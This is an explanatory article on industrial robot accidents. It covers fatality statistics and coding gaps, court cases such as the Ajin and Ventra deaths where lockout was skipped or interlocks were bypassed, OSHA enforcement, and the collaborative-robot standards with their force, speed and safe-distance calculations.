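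Korea also has more robot deaths a year than the United States, though it has only about a sixth of the population. Industrial robots hurt 355 people there from 2011 to 2020, 29 of whom died, according to national statistics cited in Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. That is almost three deaths a year, compared with 1.6 in Layne's US data.

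The number of robots in Korea probably explains much of this. Korea had 932 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2020, more than seven times the world average of 126, according to The Korea Times' *Robots can reduce workplace injuries by 8%* (2023). Korean workplaces are also dangerous in general, with a fatal injury rate more than three times Japan's. The Korean statistics may also include a larger share of the deaths than a keyword search finds.

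But the Korean counts also have inconsistencies. Lee and colleagues report no more than 49 accidents in any year, yet they cite an earlier study of 273 accidents between 2011 and 2015, an average of about 55 a year. They also say the lowest count was in 2007, two years before their series starts.

### Counting robots without a code for them

In the United States, the main obstacle to counting robot accidents is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury classification system had no separate code for robots until 2022. A surgical robot, for instance, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. The 41 deaths Layne identified were recorded under several headings, including 13 under machinery for metal, wood and special materials, 11 under miscellaneous machinery and seven under vehicles, so nobody could have found them all by looking up a single category. Claims Journal (2019)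 quotes NIOSH as saying that the lack of standard codes makes it hard to establish how often robots injure people.

Accident investigators have the same difficulty. Those in Washington State look for robot cases by searching the state's injury data for keywords and reading safety inspectors' reports, according to CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*.

Officials can record industrial robots as a separate cause of death, which gives anyone counting such deaths a place to start. Officials in Japan did this in Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)*, a list of workplace deaths from 2025, where they entered "industrial robot" as the cause of a temporary worker's death on a welding line.

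A keyword search, by contrast, finds a case only if the coder's account contains one of the search terms. Five of Layne's 41 accounts did not contain the word "robot" and turned up through other terms. Layne suggests that "manipulator", "effector" and "AMR" (autonomous mobile robot) might have found more. Searching for robot makers' names would not help, because the census removes them.

Even a complete list of deaths would leave the causes unclear. To prevent the next accident, an engineer needs to know whether the gate had a working interlock, whether the arm was waiting for a signal, and who or what restarted it, but a short account may include none of this. Sanders, Şener and Chen found the same problem in the severe-injury reports and asked for more structured and detailed accounts.

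For deaths and injuries from 2023 onwards, the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a new version of the coding system, which solves only part of the problem. It includes a code for "Autonomous or robotic system failure", listed under safety controls and equipment among the factors that may have contributed to an accident. The code therefore marks a failure and does not identify the machine as a robot. Many of the robots in Layne's data may have been doing exactly what their programs required when they hit someone, and a coder would have no obvious reason to call that a system failure.

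The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2020 *Request for Comment* included draft codes for drones and self-driving vehicles. Layne wrote in 2023 that the bureau was also considering codes exclusively for robots. But the bureau's summary of the final changes lists no new code for recording an industrial robot as the machine that injured someone.

The new event codes also distinguish injuries during a machine's normal operation from injuries during maintenance or a malfunction, which may be a more useful change. Researchers would still have to find the robot cases by keyword, but they could then compare the share of maintenance deaths from year to year without depending on how much the coder wrote. OSHA has begun using the same system for non-fatal injuries, applying the codes for the first time to employers' descriptions of injuries in 2023, according to the National Demolition Association's *OSHA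 Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025).

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Injury and Illness Classification (OIICS) Manual* treats 2023 as a break in the series, and the bureau does not revise past years of the census. So anyone who wants to recount the robot deaths of 1992 to 2022 will have to search the written accounts again.

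## How people die behind guards: jams, restarts and bypassed interlocks

Court rulings and investigation reports sometimes explain why a robot moved while someone was next to it, because lawyers and inspectors question witnesses, watch security footage and read company emails. Short entries in a fatality census rarely explain this. Cases that end up in court are not a representative sample of robot accidents, but they show in detail how a robot in a guarded cell can still kill someone.

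### A fault cleared without a lock

Regina Elsea, who was 20, had worked for about three months as a machine operator at Ajin USA, a car-parts maker in Alabama. On 18 June 2016, a machine in one of the robot cells on her line stopped because of a sensor fault. Several colleagues, including two supervisors, walked into the cell to deal with it, and she followed about a minute later. She was standing a foot and a half (46 centimetres) from her supervisor when a robot started up and crushed her against another piece of equipment. She died the next morning.

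A security camera filmed the entries, and a judge described the footage in *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC*, a 2023 ruling by OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations. (Joon is Ajin's legal name.) Ajin's written procedure required workers to switch the robots to manual mode, open the gate at the back of the cell and hang a personal lock on it. The open gate kept the robots off, and the locks kept anyone from closing it. Everyone who went in had to add a lock, even if others were already there.

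That day nobody added one. Whatever restarted the robot, a single lock would have prevented it, as the supervisor later conceded in court.

Ajin's managers had known for at least 20 months that employees were skipping the lockout. In October 2014 the general manager for human resources warned them about it by email, adding that "some of our management condones this practice". The safety manager complained again in November 2015 and in May 2016, six weeks before Elsea died. In the 15 minutes before the accident, the camera recorded five other entries without a lock, each with a supervisor present.

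Ajin pleaded guilty to causing a death by wilfully breaking a safety standard. The court put the company on probation and ordered it to pay $1.5 million in fines and restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. OSHA had separately proposed penalties of about $2.5 million. A judge upheld most of the violations, leaving Ajin owing more than $1.3 million (U.S. Department of Labor, 2023). OSHA also cited two agencies that supplied temporary staff to the plant (U.S. Department of Labor, 2016).

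### A robot from the next cell

Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician, died on 7 July 2015 at Ventra Ionia, a Michigan plant that made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. Her assembly line had six zones, each with its own door. The walls between the zones slid down so that robots could pass parts across. To enter a zone, a worker pressed a button and waited for a green light while that zone's robots stopped and the walls around it rose, but the rest of the line kept running.

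In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan set out the sequence of events, most of which the parties agreed on. A robot in the unloading zone had reached over the lowered wall into the welding zone to pick up a finished hitch. The hitch was misaligned, so the robot got stuck, stretched across the wall. Holbrook entered the unloading zone through its door. To free the robot, she had to stand in the welding zone and steer it with its teach pendant.

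She should have gone back out and requested entry at the welding zone's door. Instead, for reasons nobody knows, she climbed over the wall, which at that point was only 37 inches (94 centimetres) higher than the platform in front of it. Because she had not used the door, the welding zone still had power and the wall on its far side stayed down. A robot from the loading zone came through with the next hitch and crushed her head against the hitch already in place.

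That robot was supposed to enter only if the place for the part was empty, but the sensors that checked this would register an empty place if a hitch shifted by just four millimetres. The judge thought this probably happened after Holbrook had moved the stuck robot out of the way. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary from researchers who track workplace deaths in the state, instead says the loading robot arrived while the other robot was still in the welding zone. The door programming was supposed to make that impossible, so if this account is right, the programming failed as well as the sensors.

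Within hours of her death, engineers reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down all the zones involved. This change would probably have saved her, and the speed with which they made it suggests that it required no new hardware.

The state regulator issued one serious citation, for failing to use lockout, and proposed a $7,000 fine, according to CBS News' *Michigan Company Fined In Employee's Death By Robot* (2016). Holbrook's husband sued Prodomax, which had designed and installed the line. Prodomax argued that it could not have foreseen anyone climbing the wall. The judge disagreed and allowed the product liability claims to continue, because Prodomax's engineering manager had testified that the walls were there to keep people from climbing over. But the judge ruled that the program controlling the line was part of the product. That ruling ended a separate negligence claim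 and brought the case under Michigan's cap on damages for defective products.

### Restarts with someone inside

Sometimes the victim asks for the restart. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, summarises one such case from OSHA's files. On 29 March 2018 a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and told the operator to restart the equipment to check that the fault had gone. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles without trouble, then stepped into one robot's area during the third cycle. The robot came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

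Lockout could not have protected this worker during the test, because the robots had to run. Watching from outside the fence would have been safe. If the check required someone inside, the robots should have run in slow manual mode. Two uneventful cycles may have made the third seem predictable.

The person inside may also start the robot by accident. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a man who, in 1994, was adjusting a machine for a different wheel size while holding the robot's controls. He apparently activated the robot as he bent over the wheel to check the settings. The robot came in to remove the wheel and crushed him against it.

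An interlock detects whether a door is closed but not whether anyone is behind it. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser went into the machine and closed the interlocked door from inside. A robot arm then struck the worker, who survived with ruptured intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. This could have happened even if the interlock worked as designed. If the laser ran only with the door closed, standing inside may have seemed the only way to see what was wrong with it.

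A 38-year-old welding technician in Michigan died in a similar situation. Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes a car-parts line that stopped often and whose transfer robot had trouble when its sensors failed to detect a part in a storage rack. The technician was kneeling in front of the rack when the robot activated and pinned him against a part. Colleagues found the gate closed, the interlock key in place and the line in automatic mode. If he entered through that gate, he or someone else closed it behind him. He had not put his lock on the key, a step that would have kept anyone from using it to restart the cell.

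In December 2024, an 18-year-old worker went into a robot enclosure to clean a sensor, and the entrance sensors stopped the robot as they should. According to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a co-worker then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that anyone was inside, and the robot killed him. A separate reset protects people only if whoever presses the button can see the whole cell or has checked it. A personal lock protects the worker even when nobody else knows he is there.

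### Energy left in the machine

A worker can switch off the wrong machines, or too few of them. In 2021 an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, began working on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third pinned the engineer against a surface, and its gripper drew blood from the engineer's back and arm. A colleague pressed an emergency stop, and the engineer got free and fell down a chute for scrap metal.

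This account comes from two unnamed witnesses who spoke to the news site The Information. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, adds that Tesla reported a robot injury to the county as a "laceration, cut or open wound", and that it is unclear whether federal inspectors responded. The word "attacked" in the headline is misleading, since the witnesses described a robot that nobody had switched off. If someone had tried to start each of the three robots before work began, as lockout requires, they would have discovered the mistake. The emergency stop helped only because someone else was there to press it.

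Cutting the power may not be enough either. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the robot maker FANUC for $51 million over an accident at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, on 22 July 2023. In the complaint, Hinterdobler says he was helping an engineer take apart a robot that had been on the Model 3 production line. As the engineer tried to remove the motor at the base, the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force" (quoted in Rohrlich, 2025). The complaint compares the blow to that of a counterbalance weighing about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), according to Manufacturing Dive.

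These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the motor and its brake had probably been holding the arm against the counterbalance, so loosening the motor released it. An interlock or an emergency stop can't prevent that. The safeguard for it is the part of lockout that deals with stored energy.

### The man "mistaken for a box"

In November 2023 a robot crushed a man in his forties at a vegetable packing centre in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the sensors of the robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto a pallet. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) repeated a news agency's report that the machine had "apparently failed to differentiate him from the boxes". The accident was soon usually described as a robot mistaking a man for a box.

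The Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that two days after the death, police were still examining whether the robot was defective or badly designed, but said human error was the more likely cause.

The phrase also wrongly implies a recognition error if the robot had no way to tell people from boxes. Many industrial sensors detect only that something is in a certain place, and a robot that relies on one will treat a person there as the next item to pick up. Better recognition would be one possible remedy. Another would be to keep the robot from running at full force during a sensor check, which would also protect against other faults.

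An accident in Japan had a similar setting, but no one explained it that way. In June 2025, an agency worker on a welding line leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to look at the equipment, and the robot trapped him. He never recovered and died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau.

### Why workers go in unprotected

Many of these people went in because of a sensor rather than the robot arm. Elsea was trying to clear a sensor, the workers in 2018 and 2024 were adjusting and cleaning one, and the Korean technician was testing some. OSHA's list of robot investigations includes another worker, who broke a leg during a sensor adjustment in August 2020.

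People often enter a robot cell briefly to deal with a sensor. At Ajin, welding dust settled on the sensors that detected parts, and they stopped working until someone wiped them by hand. Wiping a sensor takes seconds and feels more like cleaning than repairing a dangerous machine. But it can restart a waiting robot, as in the accident with the light-beam reflector.

Lockout can take longer than such a job itself. Ajin's operators also had to replace worn welding tips inside the cells. One of them testified that this took three to four minutes with lockout and one to two minutes without. Another, Amber Meadows, changed tips four or five times a day and was in the cell for about 30 seconds each time. She described her routine as "Hurry up. Change it and get out." With that many changes, skipping lockout would save an operator roughly ten minutes a day and reduce lost production on the line.

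Entering the cell repeatedly without injury then makes the shortcut seem safe. Someone who changes tips five times a day enters a robot cell more than a thousand times a year, and a risk that would be intolerable across a whole factory can still be too small for one person to notice. The judge in the Ajin case was struck by how normal the entries looked on the video, with nobody hesitating or checking whether a supervisor was watching.

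Supervisors made it look even more normal by going in without locks. One of them explained, "When I walked up to the machine I assumed that it was locked out." Several people were already inside, and each person who entered made that assumption more convincing to the next. This is why lockout requires a lock from everyone, which is only possible if workers have locks. Meadows said she had run short of locks and shared one with a colleague. About 22 of the 30 or so employees OSHA interviewed said they had none, though the company's records showed that some of them had received one. After the accident, Ajin ordered at least 200 locks.

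In other cases the safeguards did not suit the task. Faults often appear only when the machine is running, but most guards work by stopping it. The worker in 2018 needed to see the robots complete a cycle, and the worker in 2019 may have needed the laser to fire. Holbrook had to control a robot in one zone while standing in another, and the approved route meant leaving the line and repeating the entry procedure at a second door. The shorter way was extremely dangerous, but it is not surprising that someone eventually took it.

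Poor visibility adds to the risk. A technician may have to lean in to see whether a part is seated, as the Japanese worker did, and someone kneeling behind a rack is hard to see from the control panel.

### When managers remove the guards

A company can disable a guard for everyone, though workers usually bypass one only for a single entry. Deco-Pak, a garden supplies firm in West Yorkshire, England, installed an automated bagging line in early 2015. Within weeks, someone had deliberately disabled or bypassed its safety systems, including the fencing and a device that cut the power if anyone stepped inside. In April 2017, after the line had run for about two years, its robotic packing arm fatally crushed Andrew Tibbott, 48, as he tried to clean a sensor. A court jailed the owner and fined the firm £700,000, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined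 £700,000 after death of employee*.

A system that stops production whenever someone steps inside is expensive if people have to step inside often. Managers can bypass the system or reduce the need to go in, partly through better design. At Ajin, operators could wipe some of the sensors from the front of the cell. Reaching in broke a light curtain, which stopped the robot, so nobody had to fetch a lock. The sensor that Elsea was trying to clear was too far inside to reach this way. Moving such a sensor, or protecting it from dust, would do more than another warning about lockout, because working safely would then also be quick.

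Ajin relied on warnings, mostly to managers, but it eventually dismissed an operator for skipping the lockout. She had already told OSHA's investigator that she used to skip it with her supervisor nearby.

### What OSHA can enforce

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It can still act after a robot accident because US law requires employers to comply with every safety standard that applies to their workplace and to keep the workplace free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Lawyers call the second obligation the general duty.

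The lockout rule matters most for robots. It covers cleaning, unjamming, adjusting and changing tools whenever an unexpected start could hurt someone, so replacing a welding tip legally counts as servicing even if it takes 30 seconds. OSHA can also apply rules for the other machines in a plant. It cited Ajin for five welding presses that had no guards to protect the operators' fingers.

If no specific standard applies, inspectors can cite an employer under the general duty to keep workers safe. In one case summarised by Michigan State University, the state's inspectors cited an employer for failing to protect workers from "intended or unintended motion of the robot". They suggested fences with interlocked gates as one way to comply. The wording suggests that they relied on the general duty, and it is broad enough to cover a robot that hits someone while following its program correctly as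 well as one that malfunctions.

The lockout rule covers a machine's start only if it is unexpected. According to OSHRC, a start counts as unexpected if no mechanism gives workers adequate advance notice of it. The worker who died in 2018 had asked for the restart, so an employer could argue that the rule did not apply to the test run. Inspectors might then have to rely on the general duty and show that the hazard was recognised.

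To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that the standard applied, that the employer did not comply with it, that a worker was exposed to the danger and that the employer knew. The employer can then argue that the worker's misconduct was unforeseeable, but this defence is weak if supervisors saw the same misconduct every day. For physical guards, the commission has long held that employers cannot rely on workers being careful, because guards are there partly to protect workers who are tired or inattentive.

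The size of the penalty depends heavily on what managers knew. When OSHA cited Ajin, the maximum was $12,471 for a serious violation and $124,709 for a wilful one. A violation is wilful if the employer deliberately disregarded the rules or was plainly indifferent to them. OSHA also counted each entry as a separate violation, which the judge accepted because one worker applying a lock would not have brought the next worker into compliance. Ten penalties at the wilful maximum made up more than nine-tenths of what Ajin had to pay.

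Ventra's proposed fine was $7,000, although Holbrook, too, had died after entering a robot's work area without lockout. Michigan enforces its own rules, and she died before the federal maximums rose in August 2016, but most of the difference comes from the ten wilful penalties against Ajin. OSHA had emails from Ajin's managers and a video showing repeated entries without lockout. Michigan's inspectors issued Ventra a single citation, which they did not classify as wilful.

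Such evidence is unusual, and cases weaken without it. The judge dismissed four groups of lockout charges against Ajin. Two depended on the statement of a witness who did not come to court, and the other two on phone call notes that another witness had never signed.

Inspections before an accident also have limits. OSHA carried out a comprehensive inspection of Ajin's plant in March 2016, three months before Elsea's death, and the inspector saw nobody skip the lockout. Operators later testified that supervisors had told them OSHA was there, and one recalled that "everybody was notified to be on their best behavior". A citation doesn't guarantee improvement either. Michigan's inspectors had cited the 38-year-old welding technician's employer for failures in its lockout procedures and training, and they cited it again for the same failures after he died.

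## Robots without cages: force limits, safe distances and what injury claims show

A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and the workers at Ajin and Ventra died because their jobs kept taking them inside. Since the 1990s, engineers have also tried to make moving robots safe to be near.

In the mid-1990s, Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University built machines they called "cobots" to help car workers handle heavy parts. The worker supplied the pushing force and the machine only steered, so it could not drive a part into anyone by itself. In 1997, Yamada and colleagues in Japan studied how hard a robot could press on people before causing pain. The German Aerospace Center developed light arms that could detect and react to collisions.

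Factories began to adopt light arms of this kind after Universal Robots sold its first one in 2008. The arms have rounded edges and are quick to set up for a new job. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) points out that they suit smaller companies that make many products in small batches and could not afford a large robot line.

### Four ways to share a space

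The rules took longer. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 mentioned collaboration but left the details to a later document, ISO/TS 15066, which appeared in 2016. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a space, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists:

- Monitored stop: the robot stands still with its motors powered (as in a category 2 stop) while a person is in the shared area.
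- Hand guiding: the worker leads the arm by hand.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors measure how close people are, and the robot slows down and stops before anyone can reach it.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch people while it moves, but too gently to hurt them much.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of this document, turning separate guidance into requirements of the main standard (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). Companies that build robot cells must assess the force, pressure and type of any contact between the robot and a person. They must also consider 22 kinds of task in their risk assessment, up from ten, including software integration and dismantling the cell.

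The new edition also allows very weak robots, which it calls Class I, to have less reliable safety controls than other robots. A Class I robot has a moving arm of no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons (roughly the weight of five kilograms) and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Every other robot is Class II, including most arms sold as collaborative.

The American version is R15.06-2025, the successor to the voluntary standard of 1986. A3 (2025), the trade association that publishes it, describes it as the national adoption of ISO 10218. A3 published the complete 403-page document on 29 October 2025 (The Robot Report, 2025). It includes a third part, for companies that use robot cells. Much of the added length is in the international rules for building cells, which grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI, the US standards institute.

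### A safe arm can hold a knife

The 2025 standard replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", a task in which a person and a moving robot share a space by design. The term changed because an arm's features alone do not determine whether it can hurt someone. Zanella and colleagues warn that people who believe these arms are inherently safe may not take enough precautions.

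The tool matters because pain and injury depend on pressure as well as force. Suppose an arm presses on a hand with 140 newtons. Through a flat pad of one square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre. If the arm presses with two centimetres of a knife edge a tenth of a millimetre wide, the same force produces 7,000 newtons per square centimetre. No sensible speed limit makes that acceptable. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits only for contact with blunt shapes. Under the standard, designers are to avoid sharp contact in all cases, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) explain in *ISO/TS 15066*. The designer has to cover the blade or keep people away from it.

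A large conventional arm, however, can work in a collaborative application if sensors reliably stop it before anyone gets close. One robotics engineer told Manufacturing Dive that the change of terms was overdue. The change makes the arms harder to advertise, since a manufacturer can no longer cite the standard to call the machine itself collaborative.

### How far away is far enough?

To avoid touching someone, a robot has to start braking at a distance that covers how far the worker walks while the system reacts and the robot stops, how far the robot travels in the same time, and some margins for error:

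S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + v_r² ÷ 2a + margins

Here v_h is the worker's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time, T_s the stopping time and a the robot's braking rate. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react. The robot then slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it takes another half second to stop.

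| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's travel | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 |
| Margins | | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

Most of the distance comes from the worker's own movement, so stopping the robot sooner helps more than reducing how far it moves while stopping. The margins cover errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and how far a hand can get past a sensor before being detected. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes a formula that gives the usual allowance for this reach as 128 millimetres for a light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick.

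The safe distance depends heavily on how fast the person is assumed to move. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors, uses 1.6 metres per second for someone walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. But *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which tested a small Universal Robots arm, assumed only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. With the paper's figures, and assuming steady braking, the safe distance is about 35 centimetres, compared with 63 at the standard speed for a reaching hand.

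The other values change too. Heavier loads, worn brakes and dirty sensors all lengthen the distance a robot needs. If the robot in the table braked half as hard, the required distance would rise from 1.90 to 2.95 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* therefore recommends checking the measured values during operation instead of relying on those from installation.

In a typical cell, a laser scanner near the floor monitors two zones around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how the robot runs at full speed when both zones are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops when the person enters the inner one. The zones take up floor space, and production is lost because anyone who walks past slows the robot down. The paper proposes using cameras to record where people spend their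 time and redrawing the zones to fit. This could recover some of the lost time, but the zones must also protect anyone who enters an area where people don't usually go.

### How fast may a robot hit someone?

Many jobs don't leave two metres between the worker and the robot. If contact is possible, the robot must be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone to keep the force of a collision within a limit. It can't rely on stopping when it detects contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites experiments in which robots that did this reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak of force much.

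ISO/TS 15066 calculates this speed by treating the robot and the body part as two weights with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. When they collide, the tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed, and at that moment the force is greatest. The energy that goes into the tissue is ½μv², where v is the speed of the collision and μ combines the two masses:

μ = (m_robot × m_body) ÷ (m_robot + m_body)

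A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

For the chest, the standard permits 280 newtons in a brief impact and assumes a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. Suppose the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass involved in the collision, is 15 kilograms. The reduced mass μ is then 600 ÷ 55, or 10.9 kilograms. The square root of μ times the stiffness is about 522, so the maximum speed is 280 ÷ 522, or 0.54 metres per second. That is about twice the speed limit for manual mode and a third of walking pace.

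The formula assumes that the body part can move away. A person's hand on a table cannot, and it then behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ becomes simply the mass of the robot. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard has no separate speed formula for this, and they recommend using the heavier value. The difference is small for the chest and very large for the hand:

| Body part | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/m) | Mass (kg) | Speed if free to move (m/s) | Speed if trapped (m/s) |
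|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 | 25,000 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Back | 420 | 35,000 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Hand | 280 | 75,000 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.26 |

These speeds are for a 15-kilogram robot and an impact that lasts less than half a second. If the robot keeps pressing, the permitted force is half as high. This lower limit matters for accidents like the die-cast operator's in 1984, in which lasting pressure caused the harm.

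Most collaborative arms back away after a collision, so a trapped hand may feel only a brief blow. Kirschner and colleagues found that ISO/TS 15066 is inconsistent about whether such a contact counts as brief. In one place it counts only if the person can move away, while elsewhere the test seems to be how long the contact lasts. For a trapped hand and a Universal Robots UR10e, the arm could move at 1.25 metres per second under one reading but only 0.28 under another.

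They then tested the formula on four commercial arms by driving them into a device that measures force. They skipped the faster reading for the hand because they expected forces above 500 newtons, more than the device could take. At the slower speeds, the formula predicted 280 newtons, but a Techman arm produced 427 at one point in its workspace and 292 at another. For the back, the forces were mostly far lower than predicted. The formula was therefore too lenient where a hand could be trapped and often stricter than necessary elsewhere.

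A likely reason is the standard's estimate of the robot's effective mass, which is the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. The real value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the resulting speed limit "severely conservative", but Zanella and colleagues show that the mass estimate can be too high or too low. Better estimates would not solve everything. Kirschner and colleagues used a more exact estimate for a Franka Emika arm, and the arm still hit the hand device with up to 413 newtons.

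They recommend measuring the forces instead of calculating them, but estimate that testing three contact points on the robot against two body parts takes more than five hours. A company would have to repeat the tests after every change to the cell. That is a serious drawback for arms whose main attraction is switching quickly between jobs, and it gives companies a reason to skip the tests.

### Measuring pain

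The force limits are meant to keep contact at or below the point where it begins to hurt. To find that point, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small, blunt-edged block against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, and the volunteers pushed a button when they felt pain, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). The pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066 come from this project.

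The standard sets its limit at the 75th percentile of the results, the pressure by which three quarters of the volunteers had reported pain. A robot that just meets the limit would therefore cause most people slight pain, though it should not injure them.

Most of the other limits have a weaker basis. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, explain that the committee estimated the force limits for blunt contact from earlier literature and regarded them as preliminary. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition still kept the limits unchanged.

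Behrens and colleagues tried to replace them with measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, leaving out the neck muscle because their doctors thought blows there too dangerous. A hand-cranked device squeezed the body part slowly, and a pendulum struck it a little harder each time until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so they would not tense up before each blow. The tests caused no injuries, not even slight ones.

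Some of the proposed limits are much lower than the old ones. For a blunt impact on the chest, the limit would fall from 280 to 110 newtons. In the chest example, this would cut the permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.21 metres per second, so the robot would take more than twice as long over each movement. Men could bear more than women at many places on the body. At the breastbone, the typical man's threshold for a blunt impact was about 1.7 times the typical woman's. The proposed limits are based on a workforce that is 70 per cent male, so they protect women less well.

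The team also disputes the Mainz pressures. A control group of 11 people, tested with the same kind of block, felt pain at lower pressures. The Mainz values were nearly three times as high on average, and almost seven times as high for the abdomen. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but the Mainz figures for the abdomen also seem inconsistent, because the pressure implies a force of about 335 newtons and the same researchers reported only 36. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men and obtained pressures much closer to those of the control group.

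Other critics object to using pain at all. Germany's commission for workplace safety standards argued in KANBrief (2014) that standards should classify the severity of injuries by the physical stress on the body rather than by pain. Pain is subjective and begins well before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force at which pain does. Three times their chest limit would be 330 newtons, which would permit a speed of 0.63 metres per second. So the same experiments could justify cutting the speed that present rules allow by more than half if the aim is to prevent pain, or raising it slightly if the aim is to prevent bruises.

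Further experiments have not produced agreement on how much force causes pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes impact tests on 37 people whose results differed considerably from those of earlier studies, because each team used different contact conditions. Laboratory tests also leave out much of what happens at work, since the volunteers were healthy, knew that a blow was coming and could end the test whenever they liked.

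### What the Ohio claims show

Injury records should show whether these limits work in practice. Suresh and colleagues studied the largest collection, 1,076 Ohio compensation claims from 2001 to 2020. About 85 per cent were medical-only, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days and the insurer paid only for treatment. The most common injuries were open wounds and bruises.

A few claims were far worse. One was for a death. Six people could never work again, and their claims made up almost half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

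Many of the injuries had little to do with a robot's movement. About a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting parts into a machine that a robot serves. Another tenth were slips, trips and falls, which cost almost three times as much as the average claim. In at least 19 per cent of the claims, the robot had no power. The total therefore covers all kinds of injuries in jobs that involve robots, including many in which no robot hit anyone.

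Reviewers classified 75.7 per cent of the study's claims as involving "robotic arms for collaborative applications", but this does not establish that robots without cages cause most robot injuries. The reviewers had only a description of one to three sentences for each claim, and they counted shared tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding as collaborative. A welder who loads parts for a conventional fenced robot could easily fall into this category. Welders and related trades were the largest occupational group, with 11 per cent of claims.

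Collaborative arms were also too new and too rare to have plausibly caused three quarters of the injuries over the whole period. The claims begin seven years before Universal Robots sold its first arm, and even by 2020 such arms were a small share of the world's industrial robots.

The study's data on cages support the same conclusion. In 55 per cent of claims, the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was caged. They recorded 336 robots as uncaged but 815 as collaborative. Even if every uncaged robot was collaborative, the other 479 collaborative robots, or 59 per cent, were caged or might have been. The 75.7 per cent is better understood as the share of claims in which someone was working with a robot in some way. It is almost no help in judging whether force-limited arms are more or less dangerous than fenced ones.

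Robot-related claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, and claims with more than a week off work fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards may have contributed to the decline, including the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative applications. This is a conjecture, because the study does not compare companies that followed the standards with companies that did not. The 2016 document also cannot have prevented any injuries in the first 15 of the 20 years.

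Other explanations are possible. Ohio had fewer factory workers at the end of the period than at the beginning, and the last year was the first year of the pandemic. Very large employers often insure themselves and do not appear in the data, so a change in which companies self-insure could also affect the count. The researchers did not have reliable employee numbers for every company, so they could not calculate injury rates. Still, if the number of robots in Ohio grew as it did elsewhere, claims per robot probably fell a great deal, as deaths per robot did nationally.

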